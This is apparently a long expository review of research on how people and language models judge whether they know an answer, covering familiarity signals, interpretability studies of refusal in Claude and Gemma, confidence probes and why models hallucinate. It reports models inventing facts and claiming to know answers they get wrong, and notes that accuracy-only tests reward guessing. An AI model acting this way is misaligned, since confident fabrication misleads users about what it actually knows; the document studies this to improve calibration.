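Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, separated the two explanations using arithmetic problems. People saw problems such as 23 × 27, some many times, and had 0.85 seconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. The deadline was meant to be too short for them to retrieve the answer before deciding. They had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve, and longer if they chose to calculate.

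Reder and Ritter found that people's feeling of knowing followed their familiarity with the terms of a question, not their knowledge of the answer. The feeling had at first seemed to grow with knowledge of the answers, because people who have seen 23 × 27 many times are familiar with both the numbers and the answer, 621. Reder and Ritter distinguished the two by varying people's exposure to whole problems separately from their exposure to the parts. Someone who has practised 23 × 27, for example, recognises the numbers in 23 + 27 but has no practised answer to retrieve.

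Familiarity is a useful shortcut because it is fast. Reder found that people can say whether they know an answer much sooner than they can begin to give it, which lets them avoid a pointless search. The shortcut fails when something is familiar for reasons unrelated to knowing the answer. Experimenters have produced a false feeling of knowing by making people familiar with pairs of words from a question.

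Familiarity is probably not the only source of the feeling of knowing. People who can't recall an actor's name may remember its first letter or one of his films, and these fragments can make them feel that they know the name. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts early and that fragments matter later, but only if the question was familiar enough to start a search. In *The Feeling of Knowing* (2000), Koriat argues that such feelings come from rules of thumb that people apply unintentionally, not from direct access to what is in memory.

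### Tracing a refusal inside Claude

A language model might likewise decline to answer because a name is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks the fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model Anthropic released in October 2024.

The units of a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. So the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the units' output using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled features by reading the passages that activated them. One feature might respond to Texas, for example, and another to requests for a capital city.

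For each prompt, the researchers then calculated how strongly the active features raised or lowered one another's activity and the probability of the next token. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to the output. They removed the weaker connections and grouped related features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement network, which copies Claude imperfectly. It uses Claude's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them. It also includes correction terms with no known meaning wherever the features fail to match Claude. The researchers therefore treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the activity of the same features in Claude itself.

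### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Outside the chat format, they supplied the start of a sentence about the sport he plays, and the model completed it with "pickleball". Next-token training naturally produces this behaviour, since such sentences usually end with a sport. When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him.

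The graph for the chat version contained two competing pathways. One ran from sport-related features and made the name of a sport more likely. The other led to the apology through a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". Features that respond to the chat format activated this group directly, so it seems to be active by default in any conversation. A group of "unknown name" features added to its activity, and these too seem to switch on for any name unless something suppresses them.

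When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" group of features, and Claude answered "Basketball".

The same mechanism can produce a fabrication. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. Several known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to weaken the default refusal. Once Claude had begun to answer, a famous paper from his field was a plausible guess.

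The interventions mostly supported this account:

| Question | Change to Claude's activity | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate known-answer and known-entity features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes answers with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate unknown-name features | Not enough to cause a refusal |
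| A paper by Batson | Activate known-answer features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly suppress known-answer features | Eventually declines |

The result in the third row was unexpected. If unfamiliarity promotes refusal, activating the unknown-name features should have made Claude less willing to answer about Jordan. The researchers also had to push the features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

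Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their examples from these successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Karpathy example therefore shows that a familiar name can lead Claude to fabricate an answer, but not how many of Claude's fabrications happen this way.

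### The same signal in Gemma and Llama

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in smaller models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest.

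They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activity x at one layer as a sum of a few fixed directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here each d is a direction, each a is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero for any given word. The researchers scored each feature by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones, or the reverse. For example, a feature active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. They looked for features that scored well on all four types of name, and found the best ones in the middle layers. One feature was active for "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for the made-up "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

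To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues used activation steering, adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity while it processed 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline to answer almost every time. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often and could lead it to make up facts about a player who doesn't exist. When the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

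The features came from autoencoders trained on a version of Gemma without chat training, yet the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal. That would explain why Claude made up a sport for Batkin outside the chat format but not within it.

As in the Claude study, the interventions were strong. The added activity was about twice as large as the existing activity, so it may have pushed the model into states that never occur in normal use. The comparison with steering by random features makes it less likely that any large disturbance would have caused the refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

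The familiarity signal also affected how Gemma retrieved facts. Certain attention heads, components that copy information from one word to another, normally move facts from the name's position to the end of the prompt. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and they attended less to a known name when the researchers added the unknown-name direction to it. Familiarity in Gemma therefore helps to control whether facts reach the answer, as well as whether the model declines to answer.

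Gemma favoured "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song, even when it didn't know the name. Steering with the signal shifted this preference in the expected direction, but only slightly.

Recognising a name also isn't enough for a model to determine which facts it knows about that person. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for another feature at the end of the question, where activity could reflect both the name and the fact requested. Among questions that a small Gemma chat model did not decline, the best such feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded to statements that something was undisclosed or still under investigation. This feature may be more specific than familiarity with a name, though some of its success could come from differences in how obscure the names were.

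### Where is uncertainty computed?

The Claude study suggests that a model recognises names with one mechanism and retrieves facts with another. Lindsey (2026) draws on this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to argue that a model could answer questions about what it knows without examining its own activity.

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, proposing that the same parts of a network produce both an answer and the model's uncertainty about it. They tested eight Gemma and Llama models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, on five sets of questions that mostly required factual recall.

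For each training question, the researchers drew 32 answers from the model and recorded the share that were right. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the final layer's activity at the end of the question, before the model answered. If uncertainty comes from the parts of the model that produce answers, any change that damages the answer should have a similar effect on the probe's prediction.

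In one test, they erased the name from the question and then restored the network's original activity one location at a time. The probability of the right answer should recover by the same fraction as the probe's prediction. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.9 with the name and 0.1 without it, and the probe's prediction is 0.8 and 0.2. If restoring one location brings the prediction halfway back, to 0.5, the probability of the right answer should also return halfway, to 0.5. This rule explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases.

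In another test, researchers switched off one component of a layer at a time. Changes in the probe's output predicted changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set, though the median share of variation explained was only 33%. Switching off random groups of components gave similar results.

These results and the Claude study can both be right, because they concern different signals at different scales. Lindsey and colleagues traced individual features that lead a chat model to decline. Teplica and colleagues trained a probe to predict accuracy and switched off large components, each of which could contain features for names as well as for facts. Switching off such a component could disrupt both kinds of feature even if they work separately. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that removing some components severely damages a model's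 ability to write coherent language.

Restoring activity is more precise, but it doesn't fully separate the two accounts either. Restoring the activity at a person's name can bring back both the facts about him and the signal that his name is familiar. The researchers also left out questions where the intact model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, because the test needs a correct answer to restore. That excluded confident errors like the one about Karpathy, in which the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact. The question of who owns Google Street View was an informative exception, because restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer.

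The attention results in Gemma suggest that the mechanisms are distinct but connected. If recognising a name makes the network retrieve more about it, disrupting recognition will change both the answer and any prediction of its accuracy. A more decisive experiment would remove one fact from a model while leaving the person's name just as familiar. If the probe's confidence fell but the model still answered instead of refusing, that would mean the probe depends on retrieval and refusal depends on familiarity.

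### Does detecting ignorance require introspection?

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate and must depend causally on that state. The model can't simply have inferred the state from its earlier output. It must also internally represent the state as its own, beyond having an impulse to produce a certain word.

Claude's statement that it can't name a paper by Batson may be accurate, but the evidence suggests Claude makes it because his name is unfamiliar, rather than because it searched for his papers. If so, the statement fails the second condition as a report about Claude's knowledge of those papers. It comes closer to meeting that condition as a report that the name is unfamiliar, though the experiments don't show that Claude represents this unfamiliarity as a fact about itself.

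An outsider with no access to the network could often make the same judgment just from how often each name appears online, and could guess that Claude knows more about Jordan than about Batson. A model can detect much of its own ignorance this way, without introspection, and people seem to do the same when they rely on how familiar a question feels. The method is least reliable for obscure facts about famous people, because the name gives little indication of whether the person or model knows the fact.

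Lindsey tested whether language models can introspect by adding activity patterns for particular concepts to several Claude models and asking whether they noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported the change before the concept had appeared in their own text, so they couldn't have inferred it by reading what they had written. This ability might one day help models judge what they know, but the experiments don't show that Claude uses it when deciding whether to answer a factual question.

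### What newer models claim to know

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups have replicated and extended the attribution-graph method, according to a joint report on Neuronpedia, a website for studying features in language models. This work supports the method but does not replicate the circuit for known names.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested the behaviour of newer models without examining their circuits. They asked each model trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answers. The two middle columns of the table are derived from their published error rates. The last column gives d′, calculated here from how often a model claimed to know answers it got right and answers it got wrong. A d′ of 0 is chance, and the researchers call a d′ of about 1 moderate.

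| Model | Answers right | Claimed to know, when right | Claimed to know, when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

All three models claimed to know the answers to more than half of the questions they got wrong. Familiar names or topics could have made them more likely to say yes, but a general tendency to say yes would produce much the same result. The study doesn't separate these explanations for the commercial models.

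Park and colleagues tried to rule out familiarity as an explanation in smaller models. They first taught the models fictional facts, then trained them to judge whether they knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions. The models also got better at judging whether they knew the fictional facts. They can't have relied on how famous the fictional topics were in their original training text. However, learning the facts would also have made the names in them familiar. A closer parallel to Reder and Ritter's experiment would make some names familiar without teaching the models the facts they are later asked about.

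## Training language models to predict whether they will be right

Commercial chat models claim to know the answers to many questions that they get wrong. Instead of relying on such claims, developers can train a model to predict, before it answers, whether it will be right. This often works well on questions like those used in training, but it is harder to tell what the model has learned. It may be detecting something about its own state, or it may have learned which questions are hard for most models, which an outsider could also learn from enough past results.

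### A prediction before the answer

Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022, alongside their work on P(True). They had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times and calculated the share of answers that were right. They then added an output to the network and trained the whole network to predict that share from the question alone. They called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated.

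They also tested how well the predictions transferred to other tasks. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Filling in the last word of a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
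| School maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia helped the model separate right from wrong answers on every other task, though much less on some than others. Calibration transferred poorly, and on the stories, for example, the model gave low probabilities to almost everything.

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although training had used only questions without added text. But an article containing the answer makes a question easier for any model, so this doesn't show that the prediction is specific to one model.

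To test whether P(IK) depended on what the individual model knew, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. The predictions therefore contained some information about the individual model, but not much.

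In a second test, they trained both models to predict A's results, and then trained both to predict B's. Model B predicted B's results better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two models predicted A's results equally well, both with an AUROC of 0.863.

### Ten models and five sets of questions

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examined what such training teaches. The researchers used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions; and a program that generated arithmetic problems. The MMLU-Pro and arithmetic questions each came in four-option and ten-option versions, making five sets in all. The researchers kept whole topics, such as philosophy or ophthalmology,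 out of training and used them for testing.

They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. Before any training, they asked each model to state its percentage chance of being right. The stated percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy.

For the training, they added adapters, which are small sets of adjustable weights that change how a network behaves while its original weights stay fixed. They also put a probe on the final layer to turn the network's activity into a number between 0 and 1. They trained the adapters and the probe together to predict accuracy from the question and its options. On the held-out topics, the correlation with accuracy rose to 0.73 on average, and it improved for every model and every set of questions. (The adapted network can no longer answer questions, so a developer would need the original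 network for that.)

### Accuracy or consistency?

A correlation of 0.73 suggests that the models learned to recognise what they know. Yax and colleagues checked this by comparing the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how strongly a model's probabilities concentrate on one option. If p is the set of probabilities that the model gives to M options, and H is the entropy,

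consistency = 1 − H(p) / ln M

Consistency is 1 if a single option has all the probability and 0 if all the options are equally likely. It is closely related to semantic entropy, except that the options are already fixed and there is no need to draw samples. The formula doesn't use the right answer:

| Option probabilities | Right option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | First | 0.90 | 0.69 |
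| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | Second | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Any | 0.25 | 0 |

The entropy in each of the first two rows is 0.43, so consistency is 1 − 0.43/ln 4 = 0.69. A model that had learned to predict its accuracy would give the first question 0.90 and the second 0.05, while one that had learned to predict its consistency would give both 0.69.

On the academic and medical questions, the trained predictions mostly followed consistency. For example, after Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its predictions about new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It gave high predictions to many questions on which it almost always chose the same wrong option. Its true accuracy on those questions was close to zero, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of blind guessing, on any question.

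In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). However, the held-out topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training questions included multiplication by larger numbers as well as addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers. These topics are much more alike than ophthalmology and other branches of medicine. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on academic or medical questions, their predictions also followed consistency.

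Yax and colleagues then measured how far in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was from the nearest training questions. As the distance grew, the predictions matched accuracy less closely and consistency more closely.

A high correlation can hide this problem. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. On 60 of them it puts all its probability on one option, which is right 50 times and wrong 10 times. On the other 40 it gives each option 25%. A predictor that copied the model's consistency would output 1 for the first 60 questions and 0 for the rest. Its outputs would have a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy, measured as the probability the model puts on the correct option, even though it gave all ten confident errors a score of 1. Users most need warning about those errors, since the model's probabilities already show its uncertainty on the other 40 questions.

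### Two ways to predict a result

Yax and colleagues compare the two signals, accuracy and consistency, to third-person and first-person knowledge. A student may expect to do badly in organic chemistry because she always has. Her teacher could predict the same from her marks, but neither of them could use those marks to predict how she will do in French. Similarly, what the models learned about accuracy applied only to questions close to the ones in training. If the student instead notices that she is torn between two answers, she is using information about her own state, which she can do in any subject. Consistency is this kind of signal, which would explain why it transfers between subjects.

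The predictions tracked consistency early in training and accuracy only later, which fits this account. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, the link with consistency remained but the link with accuracy largely disappeared. This also shows that the probe hadn't simply copied the option probabilities the network was about to produce.

Any such training may be limited, because a model that has learned a falsehood as thoroughly as a fact may be in the same internal state when it repeats either one. Yax and colleagues suggest that people have the same difficulty and cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw depended more on how consistent their judgments were than on how accurate those judgments were.

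Several features of the study limit its conclusions. The models were small, and the researchers stored each weight in only 4 bits to save memory. The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

The rise from 0.04 to 0.73 also combines two changes, the addition of adapters and the switch from percentages the models wrote to a trained probe. Even without adapters, a model may contain useful information that its written percentages don't reflect, particularly since the researchers gave chat models the questions as plain text instead of in the chat format used to train them. Training a probe on the unmodified network would show how much of the improvement came from each change. The comparison between accuracy and consistency doesn't have this problem, because both correlations use the same trained predictions.

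### Being surer than another model

If a model's confidence reflects what that specific model can do, it should help predict which of two models will do better on a question. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested this on 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six sets of questions covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming. The researchers asked each model whether it could solve each problem, yes or no, and separately checked whether it could.

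Moran and Whiting use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to judge which questions it can answer, beyond what it could tell from a sense of difficulty that all models share. The model must make this judgment without first solving the problem. For example, someone can correctly predict that most people would struggle with a question about Byzantine tax law without assessing her own knowledge. She does assess it if she adds that she would do better than most because she once wrote a thesis on the subject.

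Their main measure, pairwise calibration, is based on the questions on which two models differ in confidence. It would be 1 if the more confident model always did better and 0 if there were no link between confidence and performance. On average it was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for the harder mathematics and 0.072 for the easier mathematics.

Even these small values can arise without any self-knowledge. A weak model that always predicts it will be wrong and a strong model that always predicts it will be right would score well as a pair, though neither assesses individual questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the link disappeared for every set except the easier mathematics.

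The exception instead arose because models trained to reason at length often solved the problem when the researchers had only asked whether they could, then based their answer on the result. The link was strong only between a reasoning model and one without such training, and was not statistically significant between two reasoning models. Having a model solve the problem first is a good way for a user to find out whether it can, but it requires as much work as answering.

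The models ranked the factual questions in largely the same order of difficulty. When one model answered yes and another answered no, the yes almost always came from the model that answered yes more often overall. A single scale of difficulty explained about 55% of the variation in confidence on general knowledge questions. The mathematics and programming questions did not fit a single scale, and the statistical method's assumptions failed for them, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

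The shared scale also roughly tracked real difficulty. On general knowledge, the models' shared confidence and shared performance correlated at 0.59 across all questions. The correlation fell to 0.23 on questions that divided the models, because much of the overall correlation came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong.

### How much can a yes or no reveal?

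Moran and Whiting chose yes-or-no answers because companies' models use percentage scales differently, which would make comparisons between them hard to interpret. But a model that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure may both answer yes, so a weak signal that a percentage might show is easy to miss.

They partly addressed this by asking some models about each question 20 times and using the share of yes answers as a graded measure of confidence. They compared this measure with two outside predictors. One was the average of all the models' single yes or no answers. The other was a simple classifier that used the question and counts of features, such as hedges and self-corrections, in the model's written reasoning about its confidence. The table gives the AUROC of each for predicting whether the model would be right.

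| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Easier mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Harder mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
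| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The average of all models did better than the model's own confidence in six of the seven comparisons and almost as well in the other. This shows that the shared signal is strong but doesn't rule out a private one, because averaging many judgments reduces noise. A better test would combine the average with the model's own confidence and check whether the prediction improved. The classifier's results also suggest that some models' written output contains useful signs of doubt that their yes-or-no answers don't reflect.

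A model might also have information about itself that its statements don't reveal. To look for it, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained a probe to use a model's own activity while it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained other probes to predict the same results from the activity of different models. On the full sets of questions, the other models' activity was usually about as informative. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so activity that predicted one model's success would usually predict the other's too.

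When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that exactly one of the two models got right, the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared for all three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and on all three sets of factual questions. It grew in the later layers, which would make sense if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact. It is similar in size to the differences that Kadavath and colleagues found between their models A and B. Language models thus seem to contain a little private information about what they know, but Moran and Whiting's results suggest that hardly any of it reaches their stated confidence.

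### Predicting an answer without knowing whether it is right

The best-known evidence that models can know themselves concerns their behaviour rather than their accuracy. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict simple properties of the answers they would give, such as the second letter of a reply or whether they would continue a series with an even number. The models had to make these predictions without first writing out the answer. The researchers then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour and compared how well the two predicted that behaviour on new kinds of prompt.

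Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% when GPT-4o predicted them. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted them. Since both models had this advantage, it can't be due to one being better at prediction in general. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's answers levelled off at about 35%.

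Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

They suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulating it. When asked for the second letter of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", the model may internally arrive at "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since they can't simulate a whole story before producing the first word. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?". GPT-4o predicted this slightly better, at 76.5% to 74.5%.

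Simulation also reconciles these results with those on accuracy. A model that can simulate its reply may learn how its answers would be distributed. If it would name a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". The trained models' predictions followed such proportions fairly well. The same distribution determines how consistent a model's answers are. But whether an answer is right depends on the world, so simulating it doesn't help unless the model has another way to check it. Binder and colleagues note this difference between their task and predicting accuracy.

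The evidence that models have special access to their own behaviour is mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in their training data or in how they learn, rather than because it introspects. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had two models of 8 billion parameters predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own and each other's answers, and neither predicted itself better than the other did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped outsiders predict that behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when the other models were stronger.

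### Rewarding accurate claims to know

Park and colleagues tried to train self-knowledge more directly. Their method makes many slightly different copies of a model by adding random noise to its weights. Each copy answers trivia questions and, in separate conversations, says whether it knows the answers. The method then shifts the original weights towards those of the copies that scored best, and repeats the process.

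Park and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer with "yes", 1 for any answer with "no", and 0 for a wrong answer with "yes". They did not reward a model only for matching its claim to its result, because it could then do well by answering everything wrongly and saying that it knew nothing.

The table gives d′, the measure of how well a model's claims separate right answers from wrong ones, before and after this training.

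| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 36% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 47% | 56% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 54% | 56% |

After training, these small models separated what they knew from what they didn't about as well as GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the same test. The measure of this ability doesn't correct for skill at the task, as the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ does. Higher accuracy might therefore account for some of the gains, but it can't account for all of them, because the smallest Qwen model improved greatly while its accuracy fell slightly.

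The gains also carried over to a format the model had not practised. When Park and colleagues told the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know an answer, its choice to answer or decline matched its ability to answer correctly on 78% of questions, up from 60%.

Most of these improvements could come from a better sense of which trivia questions are generally hard. The experiment with fictional facts, which were absent from the original training text, is a stricter test. In that experiment, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This suggests the training taught the model to use information about its own knowledge, or at least about its familiarity with what it had recently learned. Training a second model to predict the first one's results, as Binder and colleagues did, would help show how much of the gain is specific to the first model.

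### Sending a question to the right model

The difference between estimating a model's own accuracy and estimating how hard a question is matters to companies that run several models. Some systems send each question to the model with the highest reported confidence, or give that model's answer more weight. This works only if the more confident model tends to be more accurate.

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right. Both are right on 50, only the first is right on 20, only the second is right on another 20, and both are wrong on 10. A router that picked a correct model whenever there was one would get 90 right. But if the models rank the questions the same way by difficulty and one is simply more confident throughout, a router that picks the more confident model will always pick the same one and get only 70. Moran and Whiting found that a model's general level of confidence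 tends to carry over from one set of questions to another, and that the Gemini family was the most overconfident. Such a router would therefore favour some companies' models for reasons unrelated to the question.

A shared estimate of difficulty is still useful for deciding when to get help. A cheap model can answer the easy questions and pass the hard ones to a more capable model or a person, which only requires it to identify the hard questions. However, it will still answer the questions it consistently gets wrong instead of passing them on.

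A company choosing between equally capable models would do better to use their past results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, after training, predicted each other's correctness on exam questions about as well as their own. It proposes training a single predictor on the records of many models. On the exam questions, this predictor outperformed the alternatives tested for two other models, with an ECE of 2% or less. A router could use such a predictor without asking the models how sure they are. But if Yax and colleagues' results apply here too, the predictor may not anticipate each model's errors on subjects missing from the records, so a company would need to collect results on a new kind of question before using the predictor for it.

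## Why models guess, and scoring rules that reward admitting ignorance

The language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. It answered every time, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Semantic entropy measures this kind of disagreement between answers, so it could have flagged these as unreliable.

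*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, uses this example to introduce two questions: why next-token training produces such falsehoods even when the training text is accurate, and why so many remain after post-training, which developers often design to remove them.

### Facts that appear only once

The paper's proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training text and half random falsehoods. Any language model can sort this pile, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. The paper proves that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

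share of falsehoods written ≥ 2 × share of sorting mistakes − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a calibration error. It compares how much probability the model and the training text each give to the statements the model accepts.

Both kinds of sorting mistake lead to false output. If the model accepts a falsehood, it generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/E. The falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the pile, so it adds at least twice as much to the rate of false output as to the rate of sorting mistakes. If the model rejects a true statement, it has given that statement a low probability. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements about as much total probability as the training text does. True statements can account for at most V/E of that total, so the rest must go to falsehoods.

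For someone whose birthday never appeared in the training data, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and on average no model can tell the right date from the wrong ones better than a coin toss. Leaving aside the reply "I don't know", the formula implies that a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 of the time, or about 99.7%. A random guess at a date is also wrong about 99.7% of the time.

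The remaining step is to estimate how many birthdays the model has never seen, using the same Good–Turing estimate that researchers use to count answers missing from a sample. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further mentions would concern a birthday that the text never gave. A base model, meaning one trained only to predict the next token, should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate the share of unseen facts. The model may have memorised some of them, and the predicted errors are on facts that it never saw.

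The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The facts follow no pattern, so nothing else in the text helps to predict them.
- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, which should make matters worse.
- Questions about each fact come up as often as the fact does in text of the same kind.
- The model is calibrated in the limited sense that δ is small, as next-token training tends to ensure.

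The bound sets no minimum error rate for a chatbot because of the last assumption. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text very poorly, since most sentences about birthdays in that text give a date. Post-training can move a model away from that imitation and teach it to abstain. OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. It adds that judging when to abstain can be easier for a small model. For example, a model that can't understand Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model that understands some has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

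Missing facts don't explain every error. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Counting letters follows a simple rule, so a model shouldn't need more examples of the answer. The paper attributes such mistakes to models that represent the task badly.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so a guess can only help the score. Suppose a model is asked for 3,650 birthdays it has no way of knowing. If it guesses every time, it will get about 10 points and make about 3,640 errors, whereas abstaining would score zero with no errors.

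Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table come from OpenAI's announcement, which took them from the GPT-5 system card, the safety and performance report that accompanied the model. The other rows are calculated from those three and give points per 100 questions.

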